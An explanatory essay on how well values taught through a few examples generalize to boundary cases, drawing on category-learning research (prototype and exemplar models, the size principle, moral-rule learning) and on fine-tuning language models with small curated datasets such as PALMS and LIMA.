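# How well values taught through a few examples generalize to boundary cases

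## How categories are learned from examples, and what a boundary case is

People learn many of their values from cases. A parent teaching a child tact rarely defines it, but says that it was rude to announce on the bus that a stranger was fat, that it was right to tell a friend quietly about the spinach in her teeth, and that an uncle who asks whether his cake is dry should get a gentle answer. After a few lessons like these, the parent hopes the child will be tactful in situations they haven't discussed.

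Many of those remarks are easy because they are nearly the same as one already discussed. A case that doesn't closely resemble any of the lessons is harder. Suppose a classmate reads a poem aloud and asks, in front of everyone, what is wrong with it. The request is like the uncle's, but the audience is like the one on the bus, and the three lessons don't show which similarity should count for more. The child's answer will depend on what the child took from the lessons and which cases seem alike to the child.

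Psychologists have studied this problem for decades under the name of category learning. They mostly use invented categories of shapes, dot patterns or cartoon animals so that they can control exactly what a learner has seen. Developers of language models, the AI systems that produce text, now also face the problem in practice, because they often teach a model a value by showing it a small set of chosen cases. In both fields, an *example*, or *exemplar*, is a single labelled case from which a learner picks up a category or a value. A *boundary case* is one that a competent judge could place on either side of the boundary, or one that the examples do not settle. A case often fits both descriptions, but it may fit only one.

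### Definitions, prototypes and remembered cases

The classical view, the oldest account of categories, holds that to know a category is to know its definition, a set of features that all members share and that together rule out everything else. Examples only help a learner find that definition. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, raise three objections. Definitions are very hard to find, even for a word like "bachelor", which seems to mean an unmarried man but does not comfortably fit the Pope. People disagree about membership, such as whether a starfish is a fish. They also consider some members better examples than others, and rate a robin and an eagle differently as birds even though both satisfy any definition of "bird".

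Eleanor Rosch, the psychologist who did most to document these ratings in the 1970s, argued that the members of an everyday category are related by family resemblance. They tend to share several features, but no single feature has to be common to all of them. Such a category has a *prototype*, its central or average member, which doesn't have to be one of the examples seen. In a *prototype model*, people judge a new case by its similarity to each category's prototype.

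Michael Posner and Steven Keele had already produced the classic evidence in 1968. They made prototypes out of nine dots placed on an invisible grid, shifted each dot a little to produce distorted versions, and trained people to sort the distortions without showing them the prototypes. Goldstone and colleagues recount that these people later classified the prototypes better than new distortions, and that their accuracy on a distortion depended strongly on how close it was to its prototype. People seemed to have extracted an average and discarded the rest.

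Murphy (2002), in the chapter *Theories*, explains that most researchers take a prototype to be a summary of the whole category, usually a list of features with weights. For weapons, "can do harm" would carry a high weight and "made of metal" a low one. Rosch explicitly denied that she meant a single ideal specimen, although the word "prototype" suggests one.

A learner might also store the examples without any summary. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that a new case calls up similar cases from memory, and that people classify it by the labels of those cases. A theory on which people judge a new case by its summed similarity to all the stored examples is called an *exemplar model*. Robert Nosofsky generalized Medin and Schaffer's model in papers of 1984 and 1986, and his version became the standard one. It can also account for the dot patterns,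 because an unseen prototype resembles many of the remembered distortions, so its summed similarity is high even if the learner never computed an average.

Finally, learners may look for a rule. In *rule-based generalization*, they judge a new case by one or a few features and ignore the rest. Rule theories lost support in the 1970s and 1980s but later recovered. This was partly because Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri showed that a model that forms simple rules and memorizes occasional exceptions predicts human answers well. Rules can also override similarity. Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object three inches across. They tended to call it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, apparently because they knew that quarters do not come in that size. When researchers repeated the experiment with a richer description of the object, people's classifications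 followed similarity.

### The formulas

Exemplar and prototype models share most of their mathematics, which makes them easy to compare. Both start from a distance *d* between two cases. The distance adds up the features on which the cases differ, and it gives more weight to features that the learner attends to. Similarity *s* then falls exponentially with distance:

s = exp(−c·d)

The constant *c* is the learner's sensitivity. When it is high, a single difference is enough to make two cases seem unrelated. In the exemplar model, the probability that the learner puts a case in category A is

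P(A) = (summed similarity to A's examples) ÷ (summed similarity to all examples)

The prototype model uses the same ratio but makes only two comparisons, one with each prototype.

The differences add up inside an exponential, so each one multiplies the similarity by a fixed fraction. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, points out that this reproduces the multiplicative rule that Medin and Schaffer started with. They motivated the rule with the example of a mannequin, which resembles a human in many respects but which nobody takes for one. If the difference between living and lifeless multiplies the similarity by something close to zero, the similarity stays low however closely the mannequin resembles a human in other respects. Such cases are harder to explain with an additive rule.

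Multiplication also gives more weight to one close match than to many loose ones. Murphy imagines an animal that is almost identical to two remembered dogs and that matches each of 25 remembered possums on three features but differs on three others. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.25, the animal's total similarity is nearly 2.0 to the dogs and about 0.39 to the possums, so it is classified as a dog.

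### Nine remarks

Medin and Schaffer's best-known set of examples has four yes/no features, which researchers have presented as geometric shapes, cartoon faces and drawings of rockets. The features could equally describe a critical remark: whether it is true, asked for, kindly put and private. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, 1010 is then a true remark that nobody asked for, kindly put, in public. Imagine a teacher who labels five remarks tactful (A) and four tactless (B):

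- A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

No single feature determines whether a criticism passes. For example, a mistaken criticism passes if it is requested, gentle and private (0111), but a true, requested one fails if it is blunt and public (1100).

The remark 1110 is true, asked for, kindly put and public. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the exemplar model gives 1110 a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.2 to 1010, which differs by one feature, and 0.04 to each of the other three tactful remarks, which differ by two. These add up to 1.32. Among the tactless remarks, 1100 and 0110 each differ by one feature (0.2 each), 0000 differs by three (0.008) and 0001 by four (0.0016), for a total of about 0.41. The probability of classifying 1110 as tactful is therefore 1.32 ÷ 1.73, or 0.76. For 1010, the totals are 1.416 for tactful and 0.128 for tactless, which gives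 a probability of 0.92.

In the prototype model, taking the most common value of each feature gives 1111 for category A and 0000 for category B. The second feature in category B is a tie, because half of the tactless remarks were asked for and half were not, and researchers usually set a tie to 0. The remark 1110 differs from the tactful prototype in one feature and from the tactless one in three, and the model gives it 0.96. The remark 1010 differs from each prototype in two features and gets 0.50. The table also includes two remarks that the teacher never mentioned.

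| Remark | Code | Teacher's label | Exemplar model, P(tactful) | Prototype model, P(tactful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, asked for, kind, public | 1110 | tactful | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| True, unasked, kind, public | 1010 | tactful | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| True, asked for, kind, private | 1111 | none | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
| True, unasked, blunt, public | 1000 | none | 0.42 | 0.04 |

So 1010 is a boundary case on one theory but a clear case in the exemplar model, because two tactful remarks (1110 and 1011) differ from it by only one feature and every tactless remark differs by more. The remark 1110 is closer to the ideal, but two tactless remarks differ from it by only one feature.

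The figure of 0.50 is somewhat sensitive to the assumptions. If the tie is broken the other way, making the tactless prototype 0100, or if the learner ignores whether anyone asked for the remark, both 1110 and 1010 come out at 0.83. A prototype model cannot make 1010 clearer than 1110, no matter how it weights the features, which is why Medin and Schaffer chose the pair as a test.

The untaught remark 1000 is closer to the problem of teaching a value. It is plainly tactless in the prototype model but nearly a toss-up in the exemplar model. Better memory does not help much. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.05 instead of 0.2, the probability of classing the taught remark 1110 as tactful rises from 0.76 to 0.91, but for 1000 it only moves from 0.42 to 0.36. The rules "tactful if true" and "tactful if kindly put" each sort seven of the nine examples correctly, but they classify 1000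 differently.

### How the rivalry stands

Medin and Schaffer gave the nine-item set, in the form of geometric figures, to 32 people, who guessed each figure's category and received feedback for up to 16 passes through the set. On average they made 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, an order that the exemplar model predicts and the prototype model rules out. The evidence is weaker after training, when people rated 1010 only slightly higher than 1110 and the difference was not statistically significant. The task was also hard, and only 19 of the 32 ever completed a pass without error. When the experimenters included the prototype 1111, which nobody had seen before, nobody recognized it as new, a result that fits either model.

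Exemplar models dominated the field for the next two decades, until Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that the usual experiments encouraged people to memorize individual items. Those experiments had about four items per category and two categories that were hard to tell apart, and researchers fitted their models only after long training. Smith and Minda followed learners from the start, using six-letter nonsense words, seven per category. In these larger, better separated categories, the prototype model fit the data much better early in learning, and the exemplar model slowly narrowed the gap. In small, poorly separated categories, the exemplar model fit better even early in learning.

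Their second experiment shows the shift. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of it in which each category had one exception, a word that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. The 16 participants received the correct answer every time, but on average they put the exceptions in the wrong category at first. They did not improve over the first three of ten stretches of training, by which point they had seen each exception a dozen times, and began to get the exceptions right only about halfway through. It seems that a learner who has grasped a category's general pattern can keep misclassifying an exception that the teacher has explicitly labelled.

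Other work suggests that learners don't always move from prototypes to exemplars. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* tracked individual learners and found that many started with a strategy simpler than a prototype, generalizing by a single informative feature. Later they generalized by similarity to remembered examples across several features. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, found a shift from exemplars toward prototypes. They added a fifth item to Medin and Schaffer's category B to break the tie in its prototype, and drew the items as robots. Their 44 students relied more on prototypes as learning went on, especially the faster learners. This result is tentative because the exemplar model fitted 26 of the 44 better over the whole experiment, and accuracy on 1110 and 1010 differed only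 in the second half, where the difference was borderline significant.

*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) is the study closest to teaching a value through a few good cases. Participants learned two invented species of cartoon animal, "Febbles" and "Badoons", which varied on eight yes/no features, such as a long or short neck. They trained on four examples per species, each of which differed from its species' prototype by two features. During training, they only looked at the animals with their species names. Between rounds of study and again at the end, they classified the familiar animals and new ones that differed from a prototype by zero, one, two or three features, without feedback. The researchers analysed data from 29 people.

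Accuracy on new animals fell steadily with distance from the prototype, both during learning and in the final test. During learning, people classified the training animals correctly 83% of the time and new animals at the same distance 77% of the time, a gap that a pure prototype model does not predict. By the final test the gap was no longer statistically reliable. Bowman and colleagues also fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each person's answers. In the first half of learning, the two models fitted about equally well for 66% of people. In the final test, the prototype model fitted better for 66%. Brain scans taken during learning showed activity that followed the prototype model in some regions and the exemplar model in others, so the same person may well hold both kinds of knowledge at once. The researchers looked for a shift from one to the other during learning and did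 not find one.

After almost fifty years, researchers have not settled on either theory, and the more useful finding may be that the structure of the examples affects which one applies. Bowman and colleagues chose examples that cluster around a centre, without exceptions, so a learner who remembers only the centre can classify all of them. Smith and Minda included exceptions, so anyone who masters their set has to remember at least some individual items. Someone who teaches tact with central, uncontroversial cases should probably expect prototype-like behaviour, with judgments that become less reliable the further a remark is from the ideal. The two theories also make the same predictions about most cases, because a case near the prototype is usually near several examples too. They differ mostly on cases away from the centre, which include most boundary cases.

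### Three kinds of boundary case

The formulas help to separate three situations that the phrase "boundary case" covers.

The first kind of boundary case falls between two categories. In Murphy's example, a tomato has seeds and an edible skin like a fruit, but people cook it like a vegetable and it tastes like one. In the formulas, such a case has a probability near 0.5 because it is about equally similar to both categories. The classmate's poem is also this kind of case, since the request makes it resemble one category and the audience makes it resemble the other.

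A case can also be far from every example. Murphy notes that people hesitate over an item that resembles only one category if the resemblance is weak. The probability formula does not show this weakness. If the kind, unasked, public remark 1010 also differed from all nine of the teacher's examples on six further features (perhaps a doctor is speaking to a dying patient, through an interpreter, and so on), each mismatch would multiply every similarity by 0.2. These factors cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the exemplar model still returns 0.92. But the denominator, which is the total similarity, drops from about 1.5 to about 0.0001. Bowman and colleagues use this total to measure how well an item matches what a person has learned overall, whichever category it is closer to. A learner that reports only the ratio will report the same confidence about the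 remark to the dying patient as about the one at the dinner table. In machine learning, a kind of case that was absent from the training examples is called an *out-of-distribution case*.

Competent people disagree about other cases. Goldstone and colleagues give examples such as whether a stroke counts as a disease, whether hammers are weapons and whether camels are vehicles, and add that people often contradict their own earlier answers. The difficulty in these cases need not come from the teaching examples. If a teacher labels a disputed case, the learner finds out which side the teacher takes, but other people still disagree.

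Either situation can occur without the other. Reading out a list of the dead man's faults at his funeral is far from anything in the child's three lessons, yet hardly anyone would call it tactful. A comforting falsehood told to a friend in private may closely resemble one of the lessons and still divide thoughtful people. In a test of the learner, a wrong answer about the funeral shows that the teaching has failed, but an unpopular answer about the comforting falsehood may not be a mistake.

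### Teaching a language model by examples

The simplest way to give a language model examples is to put them in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A developer might paste in five remarks labelled tactful or tactless, followed by a sixth without a label. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) defines this in-context learning as a change in a network's behaviour that happens purely through its internal activations. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change, so *in-context examples* affect the model's answers only while they are in its prompt.

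The same study offers some reason to think that findings about people bear on in-context learning. Jagadish and colleagues trained a neural network on about 10,000 classification problems written by a language model, then gave it tasks from classic human experiments. After nine training items with four features each, the network favored the same category as people on six of seven new items and was at chance on the seventh. With practice, it also behaved more like an exemplar model, as people did in Smith and Minda's experiments. However, this network was purpose-built, and the predictions of human choices were worse when the researchers used language models directly. The human results suggest what to look for in a language model, but the model itself still needs to be tested.

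In *fine-tuning*, a developer takes a model that has already been through its main training and trains it further on a chosen dataset, which changes its weights. The typical training example is a *demonstration*, a prompt together with the response the developer wants. Unlike Medin and Schaffer's figures, demonstrations usually come from only one category, since they show good responses and no labelled bad ones. The exemplar formula then fails, because if every stored example is tactful, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and any remark counts as tactful with probability 1. Something else has to limit the category, such as a minimum level of similarity or the size principle, a Bayesian result that examples favour the narrowest category that contains them.

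Developers can also use *preference pairs*, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking one as better. They use many such pairs either to train a separate model that scores responses or to adjust the language model directly. Unlike a demonstration, a pair includes a worse response, but the label only ranks the two and doesn't show where the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses falls. If one reply to the young poet is kinder than another, the label is the same whether both are tactful or both are tactless.

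All of these methods can involve what people loosely call a handful of examples, which can mean anything from five examples in a prompt to a few thousand transcripts of whole conversations for fine-tuning. Three thousand transcripts are few compared with the trillions of words in a large model's main training, but they are 600 times as many as five, and each may contain dozens of separate judgments about what to say.

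Example sets also differ in the share of possible cases they cover. Four yes/no features allow only 16 possible cases, so Medin and Schaffer's nine examples covered more than half of them. Eight features allow 256, of which Bowman and colleagues showed eight, or about 3%. If conversations differed on just 30 yes/no features, there would be more than a billion possible cases, and 3,000 distinct transcripts would cover roughly one in 360,000. Repetition varies too. The participants who learned about Febbles saw each labelled animal 24 times, whereas a prompt normally contains each example once. A model's failure on a boundary case after five examples in a prompt is therefore weak evidence about what fine-tuning on thousands of transcripts would do, and success after such fine-tuning is equally weak evidence about what five examples would do.

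Prior knowledge complicates the comparison further. Participants in a laboratory study don't already know what a Febble is, so they can learn the category only from the labelled animals. A language model has been trained on many uses of the word "tactful" before a developer gives it a single example, and a child has some experience of hurt feelings before the first lesson about the bus. Both have an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one way of extending its examples when several fit them equally well. Five examples may be enough to show such a learner which of its existing categories is meant, but far too few to teach it a new one.

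## The view that a few good examples are enough

The most optimistic view about teaching values by example relies on the learner's prior knowledge. On this view, the remarks about the bus, the spinach and the cake mainly attach a name to something the child can already recognize, and a few labelled examples can do the same for a language model.

The forum post *Communicating concepts in value learning* turns this view into a design goal for AI. Its author complained that most proposals for teaching values to machines amounted to curve fitting, with huge amounts of labelled data to specify what counts as good. People need far fewer examples, and the author thought they also better understand the meaning behind the examples. The author concluded that a machine should learn about the world mostly from unlabelled observation, and then need only a few labelled cases to pick out a concept within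 what it has learned.

Even a learner that has the right category also has many similar ones, though, and a few examples will usually fit several of them. A Dalmatian, for instance, is also a dog and an animal. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain how a learner chooses among these categories, and the best developed explanation comes from research on how people learn words.

### The size principle

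*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the idea with dice. A friend on the phone picks one die from a collection with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times, and reports a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but a ten-sided die would have had to land in its lower half twelve times in a row. The rolls are about 460 times more probable with the six-sided die than with the ten-sided one.

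The same reasoning works for categories. Suppose that a teacher draws examples at random from a category *h*, which has |h| members. Each member has a probability of 1/|h| of coming up on any draw, so the probability of a particular series of *n* examples is

p(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as all the examples belong to *h*. If any of them doesn't, the probability is zero. The *size principle* follows directly: among the categories that contain all the examples, the smaller ones make those examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. A category of 10 things beats a category of 100 by 10 to 1 after one example, 100 to 1 after two, and 1,000 to 1 after three, even though every example fits both.

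These ratios leave out what the learner believed before seeing any examples. Bayes' rule includes those beliefs by multiplying the ratios by the learner's initial odds, called the prior odds. For example, a learner might start out thinking that the broad category is 50 times as likely to be the intended one, perhaps because people name it far more often.

| Examples, all from the narrow category | Size principle alone | Odds after including the prior | Probability that the label covers the rest of the broad category |
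|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 for narrow | 5 to 1 for broad | 83% |
| 2 | 100 to 1 for narrow | 2 to 1 for narrow | 33% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 for narrow | 20 to 1 for narrow | 5% |

Two more examples of the same kind can therefore overturn a strong expectation, even though they are consistent with it. The principle also works when a developer supplies only demonstrations, because the learner needs no labelled bad cases.

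But the principle can't work alone. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, point out that a learner who considered every possible set of things equally likely would always prefer the set that contains only the examples, and so would never generalize. The 16 possible remarks in the earlier example of tact form 65,536 sets, and the smallest that includes the teacher's five tactful remarks contains only those five. Xu and Tenenbaum's model avoids this problem by considering very few categories. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, note that 15 of the toys in the original study can be grouped in over 30,000 ways, and that the model considers only 12 of those groupings. Prior knowledge therefore rules out nearly all the groupings before the learner sees any examples, and the examples are used only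 to choose among the 12 that remain.

The derivation also assumes that the examples are drawn at random. Parents and developers usually choose clear, typical cases instead. A learner who treats these cases as a random sample may infer a narrower value than the teacher intended, and will become more confident in it with each example.

### Learning a word from one or three examples

Children can learn a lot about a word from hearing it once. Xu and Tenenbaum recount a 1978 study in which an adult pointed a child toward two trays and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive green of the other tray, and about half still remembered the pairing roughly five weeks later.

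Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people narrow a word's meaning as the size principle predicts. They showed 22 students one or three photographs labelled with an invented word, such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After seeing one Dalmatian, or the equivalent vegetable or vehicle, the students chose 96% of the closest matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the items at the next level (other dogs) and 9% of those at the broadest level (other animals). After three Dalmatians, they chose 95% of the closest matches but only 16% of the items at the next level. After three different dogs, they chose 91% of the items at that level, and after three different animals, they chose 87% of those at the broadest level.

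Children of three and four showed the same pattern more weakly. In one experiment, 36 children handled real toys, and their choices at the middle level fell from 31% after one example to 13% after three closely matching ones. To test whether hearing the word three times could explain the drop, the researchers ran another experiment with 36 children in which they named a single toy three times. Those children accepted 40% of the middle-level items, compared with 6% after seeing three matching toys. The number of objects seems to have mattered, rather than the number of times the children heard the word.

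However, Spencer, Perone and colleagues reported in 2011 that people narrowed the word's meaning only when they saw the examples side by side. When people saw one example at a time, which is closer to how children usually meet words, the effect disappeared or reversed. The researchers suggested that people were comparing the pictures and remembering their shared details, not reasoning about how the teacher had chosen the examples.

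Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each to find out why earlier results conflicted. They found a large effect twice with Xu and Tenenbaum's procedure (1.27 and 1.20 standard deviations) and the reversal with Spencer and colleagues' procedure (−0.43). The order of the trials, rather than the timing of the pictures, explained the difference. People who saw three Dalmatians before a single one interpreted the single one narrowly, probably because they still had the three in mind. The narrowing therefore seems real, but a learner's reading of an example depends on what else the teacher has recently shown.

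It also depends on who chose the examples, though less strongly than it first appeared. The size principle should apply when a knowledgeable teacher picks three members of a category, but not when learners guess and happen to pick three. Xu and Tenenbaum found a very large difference between these conditions in a study of 14 adults. Lewis and Frank repeated the study five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* and found clear effects only twice. Their pooled estimate, including the original data, was 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the original figure for adults.

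The results of Jenkins and colleagues are a bigger problem for the view that prior knowledge makes a few examples sufficient, because they suggest that knowing more doesn't always help a learner make better use of the same three examples. On the Bayesian account, children who know more categories should narrow a word's meaning more sharply, since they have more narrow meanings available. But in two experiments, the children with more category knowledge generalized more broadly from several similar examples than less knowledgeable children or adults did. The Bayesian model could not reproduce this pattern even when the researchers gave it children's own judgments of similarity.

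### Learning how far a moral rule reaches

Rules also have boundaries. A rule against making a mess might forbid only making one, or it might also forbid walking past a mess one could have prevented. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued that the size principle can explain how people draw such distinctions, which other researchers had attributed to emotion or an innate moral grammar.

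The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every sample showed someone acting to cause the forbidden outcome, people extended the rule to other actions and outcomes of the same form, but not to someone who merely failed to prevent the outcome. To teach the wider rule, the experimenters had to include failures to act among the samples.

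The size principle favours this answer because violations by action are a subset of the violations the wider rule would cover. If half of the violations under the wider rule were failures to act, three examples that all involved actions would favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. May adds that children could well get such evidence at home, since recorded conversations suggest that adults mostly tell them what to do or not to do, and rarely mention what they must not allow to happen.

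But people don't need three samples. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants inferred from a single violation that a rule covered only actions. Under the same assumption, one sample would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so the size principle probably isn't the main explanation. Ayars and Nichols propose that people have learned from many earlier rules that rules usually concern actions, and apply that expectation to new ones. They call this an overhypothesis, a belief about what a whole class of rules tends to be like. On their account, whether learners think a rule covers omissions depends mainly on what they expected before the lesson.

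People also have to infer whom a rule covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults and 120 children members of one of two unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule. The adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds used the pattern of violations to judge whether the rule applied only to that group or to both. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied it to everyone, whatever the evidence. Participants of all ages chose the rule that covered both groups more often than a Bayesian learner with no prior preference would have. This is the opposite of the narrowness that the size principle produces, and the learners' own expectations again seem to be the reason.

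These experiments bear more directly on boundary cases than the ones on words, because the samples left the omissions and the other group unsettled. People resolved both in fairly predictable ways, and they can do so even for actions that no sample resembles. In *Unspoken Rules*, people who had learned only prohibitions assumed that any other action was allowed, while people who had learned only permissions assumed that any other action was forbidden. Those who had learned one of each still tended to treat the rest as allowed. If children reason like this, a child who learns tact from a list of rude remarks will probably be bolder in a new situation than one who learns it from a list of acceptable remarks, even if the two lists describe the same value.

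A learner's answer may be predictable and still be wrong. Suppose a child learns tact only from examples of rude remarks, and then says nothing all through dinner to a friend who has spinach in her teeth. The child could reasonably infer from those lessons that silence can't be tactless, but that isn't what the parent had in mind. Even perfect inference would teach the child only what the surrounding adults regard as violations, which, as May says, isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. *Learning social rules* gives the example of a law that grants the vote to men but not to women. Someone could infer the scope of that law perfectly and still have learned something unjust.

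May doubts that statistics of this kind explain how adults revise their values. Many Americans, across age groups and religious denominations, changed their minds about gay people within a few decades. May thinks this happened largely because people discovered that a child or friend they loved was gay, and could no longer square that love with their general disapproval. They noticed an inconsistency between judgments they already held, rather than inferring a rule's scope from a new set of labelled cases.

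### Moral knowledge without rules

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave the view a more general basis in the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that moral knowledge is mainly a skill of recognition, like recognizing faces, rather than a stored list of rules. His model was the artificial neural network, in which each input produces a pattern of activity across many units. This pattern can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Training on examples gradually divides the space into regions, each with a prototype at its centre. Churchland proposed that the brain acquires categories such as cruelty, betrayal and fair dealing in the same way. On his account, a morally experienced person sees a new situation as a betrayal because the pattern it produces lies close to the prototype for betrayal.

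This would explain why people can judge situations that they have no rule for, and why they often recognize more than they can put into words. Churchland also argued that two people may agree on the facts and share the same prototypes but classify a case differently because different features stand out to them. Much moral argument, in his view, is an attempt to change which features the other person notices, so that the case activates a different prototype. This is quite a convincing description of how people argue over boundary cases, but it doesn't establish which classification is right.

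In 2006 Marcello Guarini, also a philosopher, tested the idea on a small scale. He trained a simple neural network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing another to die, with details such as the motive and the consequences. Each description was labeled acceptable or unacceptable. The network then classified most new, similar cases the way Guarini would have, although nobody had given it a moral principle.

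Guarini himself noted that his classifier couldn't reconsider cases, as people often do by finding two that differ in a single respect and asking whether that respect should matter. He suggested that such revision might require something like principles after all. The new cases also involved the same kinds of considerations as the training cases. The result shows that a network can recombine familiar considerations without stated rules, but it provides little evidence about how a network would handle an unfamiliar one.

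### Eighty answers and a thousand

Guarini's network began with no knowledge of killing, motives or anything else. Large language models let researchers test the view on a system that had already learned a great deal. In an early attempt at OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on just 80 questions and answers. They chose eight categories of sensitive topics and wrote down a position on each. On human characteristics, for instance, the model was to treat attractiveness as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. A professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"), and ten addressed categories where the original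 model had done badly ("What makes a person beautiful?").

Three raters scored each text from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals in every category, and the scores rose with model size, up to 175 billion parameters. On most standard measures of ability, the fine-tuned models stayed within 1% of the originals. To check whether any well-written text would have helped, Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. On an automatic measure of toxic language, the control models scored between the originals and the fine-tuned models.

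The pattern across sizes is what we would expect if the view is right, because a larger model has presumably learned more about human attitudes for the same 80 answers to draw on. But although the test questions were new, they all targeted known weaknesses, used the same question-and-answer format as the training examples, and came from the eight categories for which Solaiman and Dennison had written positions. Comparing the original, control and fine-tuned models also can't separate the improvement due to the 70 broad answers from that due to the ten that dealt with sensitive topics directly.

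Solaiman and Dennison ran another test that was less like the training examples. They had the models complete phrases such as "People would describe her as" 800 times each, and looked at the most common descriptive words for each social group. The original models' top words for women included a slur and a body part, while the fine-tuned models favoured words like "independent", though "tomboy" also appeared. The largest fine-tuned model's top word for Muslims changed from one referring to Islamism to "heterosexual", but smaller fine-tuned models still produced words related to terrorism. For Jewish people, a stereotype about intelligence replaced derogatory words and references to genocide. The most common word is a crude measure, but the value transferred less fully here than to new questions on the chosen topics.

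Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the optimistic view as an explicit hypothesis in *LIMA*. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis proposes that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its main training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a raw model into a good assistant. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and responses. They chose 750 of these from online forums and guides, for quality and variety, and wrote most of the other 250 themselves.

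Human judges rated the model's responses equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, on 43% of 300 test prompts. The model also beat a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues separately examined 20 prompts of a kind absent from the training set, such as a request for stand-up comedy. They judged 45% of the responses excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a general sample of 50 prompts. These samples are small, but the model does seem to have applied the manner it had learned to unfamiliar requests.

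Most of those prompts tested helpfulness and style. LIMA's closest test of a moral value was a set of 30 sensitive prompts. The training set contained only 13 examples of partly or fully refusing a toxic or malicious request and explaining why, and the model responded safely to 80% of the sensitive prompts. It responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, which implies 18 of the other 20. The 13 refusals taught the model to decline requests that resembled them, such as one for a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the bad intent was only implicit.

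Later work has qualified the hypothesis without displacing it. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 general examples with 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that require several steps of reasoning. The task-specific training did far better on its task. The content of the examples therefore matters, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning only selects a format. Researchers kept the idea that examples bring out existing knowledge, but began to apply it to one domain at a time. For example, *LIMO*, by Yixin Ye and colleagues (2025), reported that about 800 carefully chosen solutions could bring out strong mathematical reasoning in a model that had already learned a lot of mathematics. The original idea also remains in teaching material. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares LIMA to students who don't realize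 they already know an answer until they see a few good examples.

The evidence from mathematics gives only limited support to the view that a few examples can teach values. A student who solves a problem correctly has shown the relevant ability, and anyone can check the answer, but a model may describe tact very well without being tactful, and a disputed case may have no answer to check against. LIMA's hypothesis concerns knowledge and style, and a value such as honesty is not obviously either. Such a value also includes a disposition to act on what one knows, even in situations unlike those in which one learned it.

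### The learner's own boundary

In the Bayesian account, every category the learner considers has a sharp edge. A probability of 33% in the table above means that the learner hasn't decided between two categories, not that the item is a borderline member of either. Once the learner settles on a category, it uses the edge that category already had. So if the teaching succeeds in the way the view describes, the learner had already drawn the boundary from other experience, and the teacher's examples only attached a label to it.

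This may be what a parent wants if the child's sense of other people's feelings comes from the same family and neighbourhood as the parent's. But the parent may think a comforting falsehood is tactful, while the child has come to see it as a kind of betrayal. The lessons about the bus, the spinach and the cake could fit both ideas, so the two would not discover their disagreement until they faced a case where those ideas led to different answers.

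Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments could hardly have detected a difference of this kind. Their test pictures included a Labrador, a basset hound, a cat and a bee, but nothing like a wolf, which people might disagree about calling a "dog". The students chose an item from outside the example's broadest category less than 0.1% of the time. This is good evidence that people can find the intended category from three examples, but it doesn't show whether two people who find it would agree about its boundary cases.

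Cases far from every example raise a different difficulty, which a commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* illustrated with burritos. In the commenter's example, a machine with superhuman engineering skills has seen millions of acceptable burritos and millions of unacceptable ones, and is asked to make another. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside would resemble the good examples more than the bad ones, because none of the examples contained such a robot. Someone replied that a learner with a good model of the world would compare burritos by meaningful features rather than raw measurements, which is the central claim of the optimistic view. But the same person conceded that even a superintelligence might not learn a "safe for humans" feature from a million scans of burritos, and that it would be more trustworthy if it had also seen what happens to people who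 eat them.

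## The view that examples leave the value undetermined
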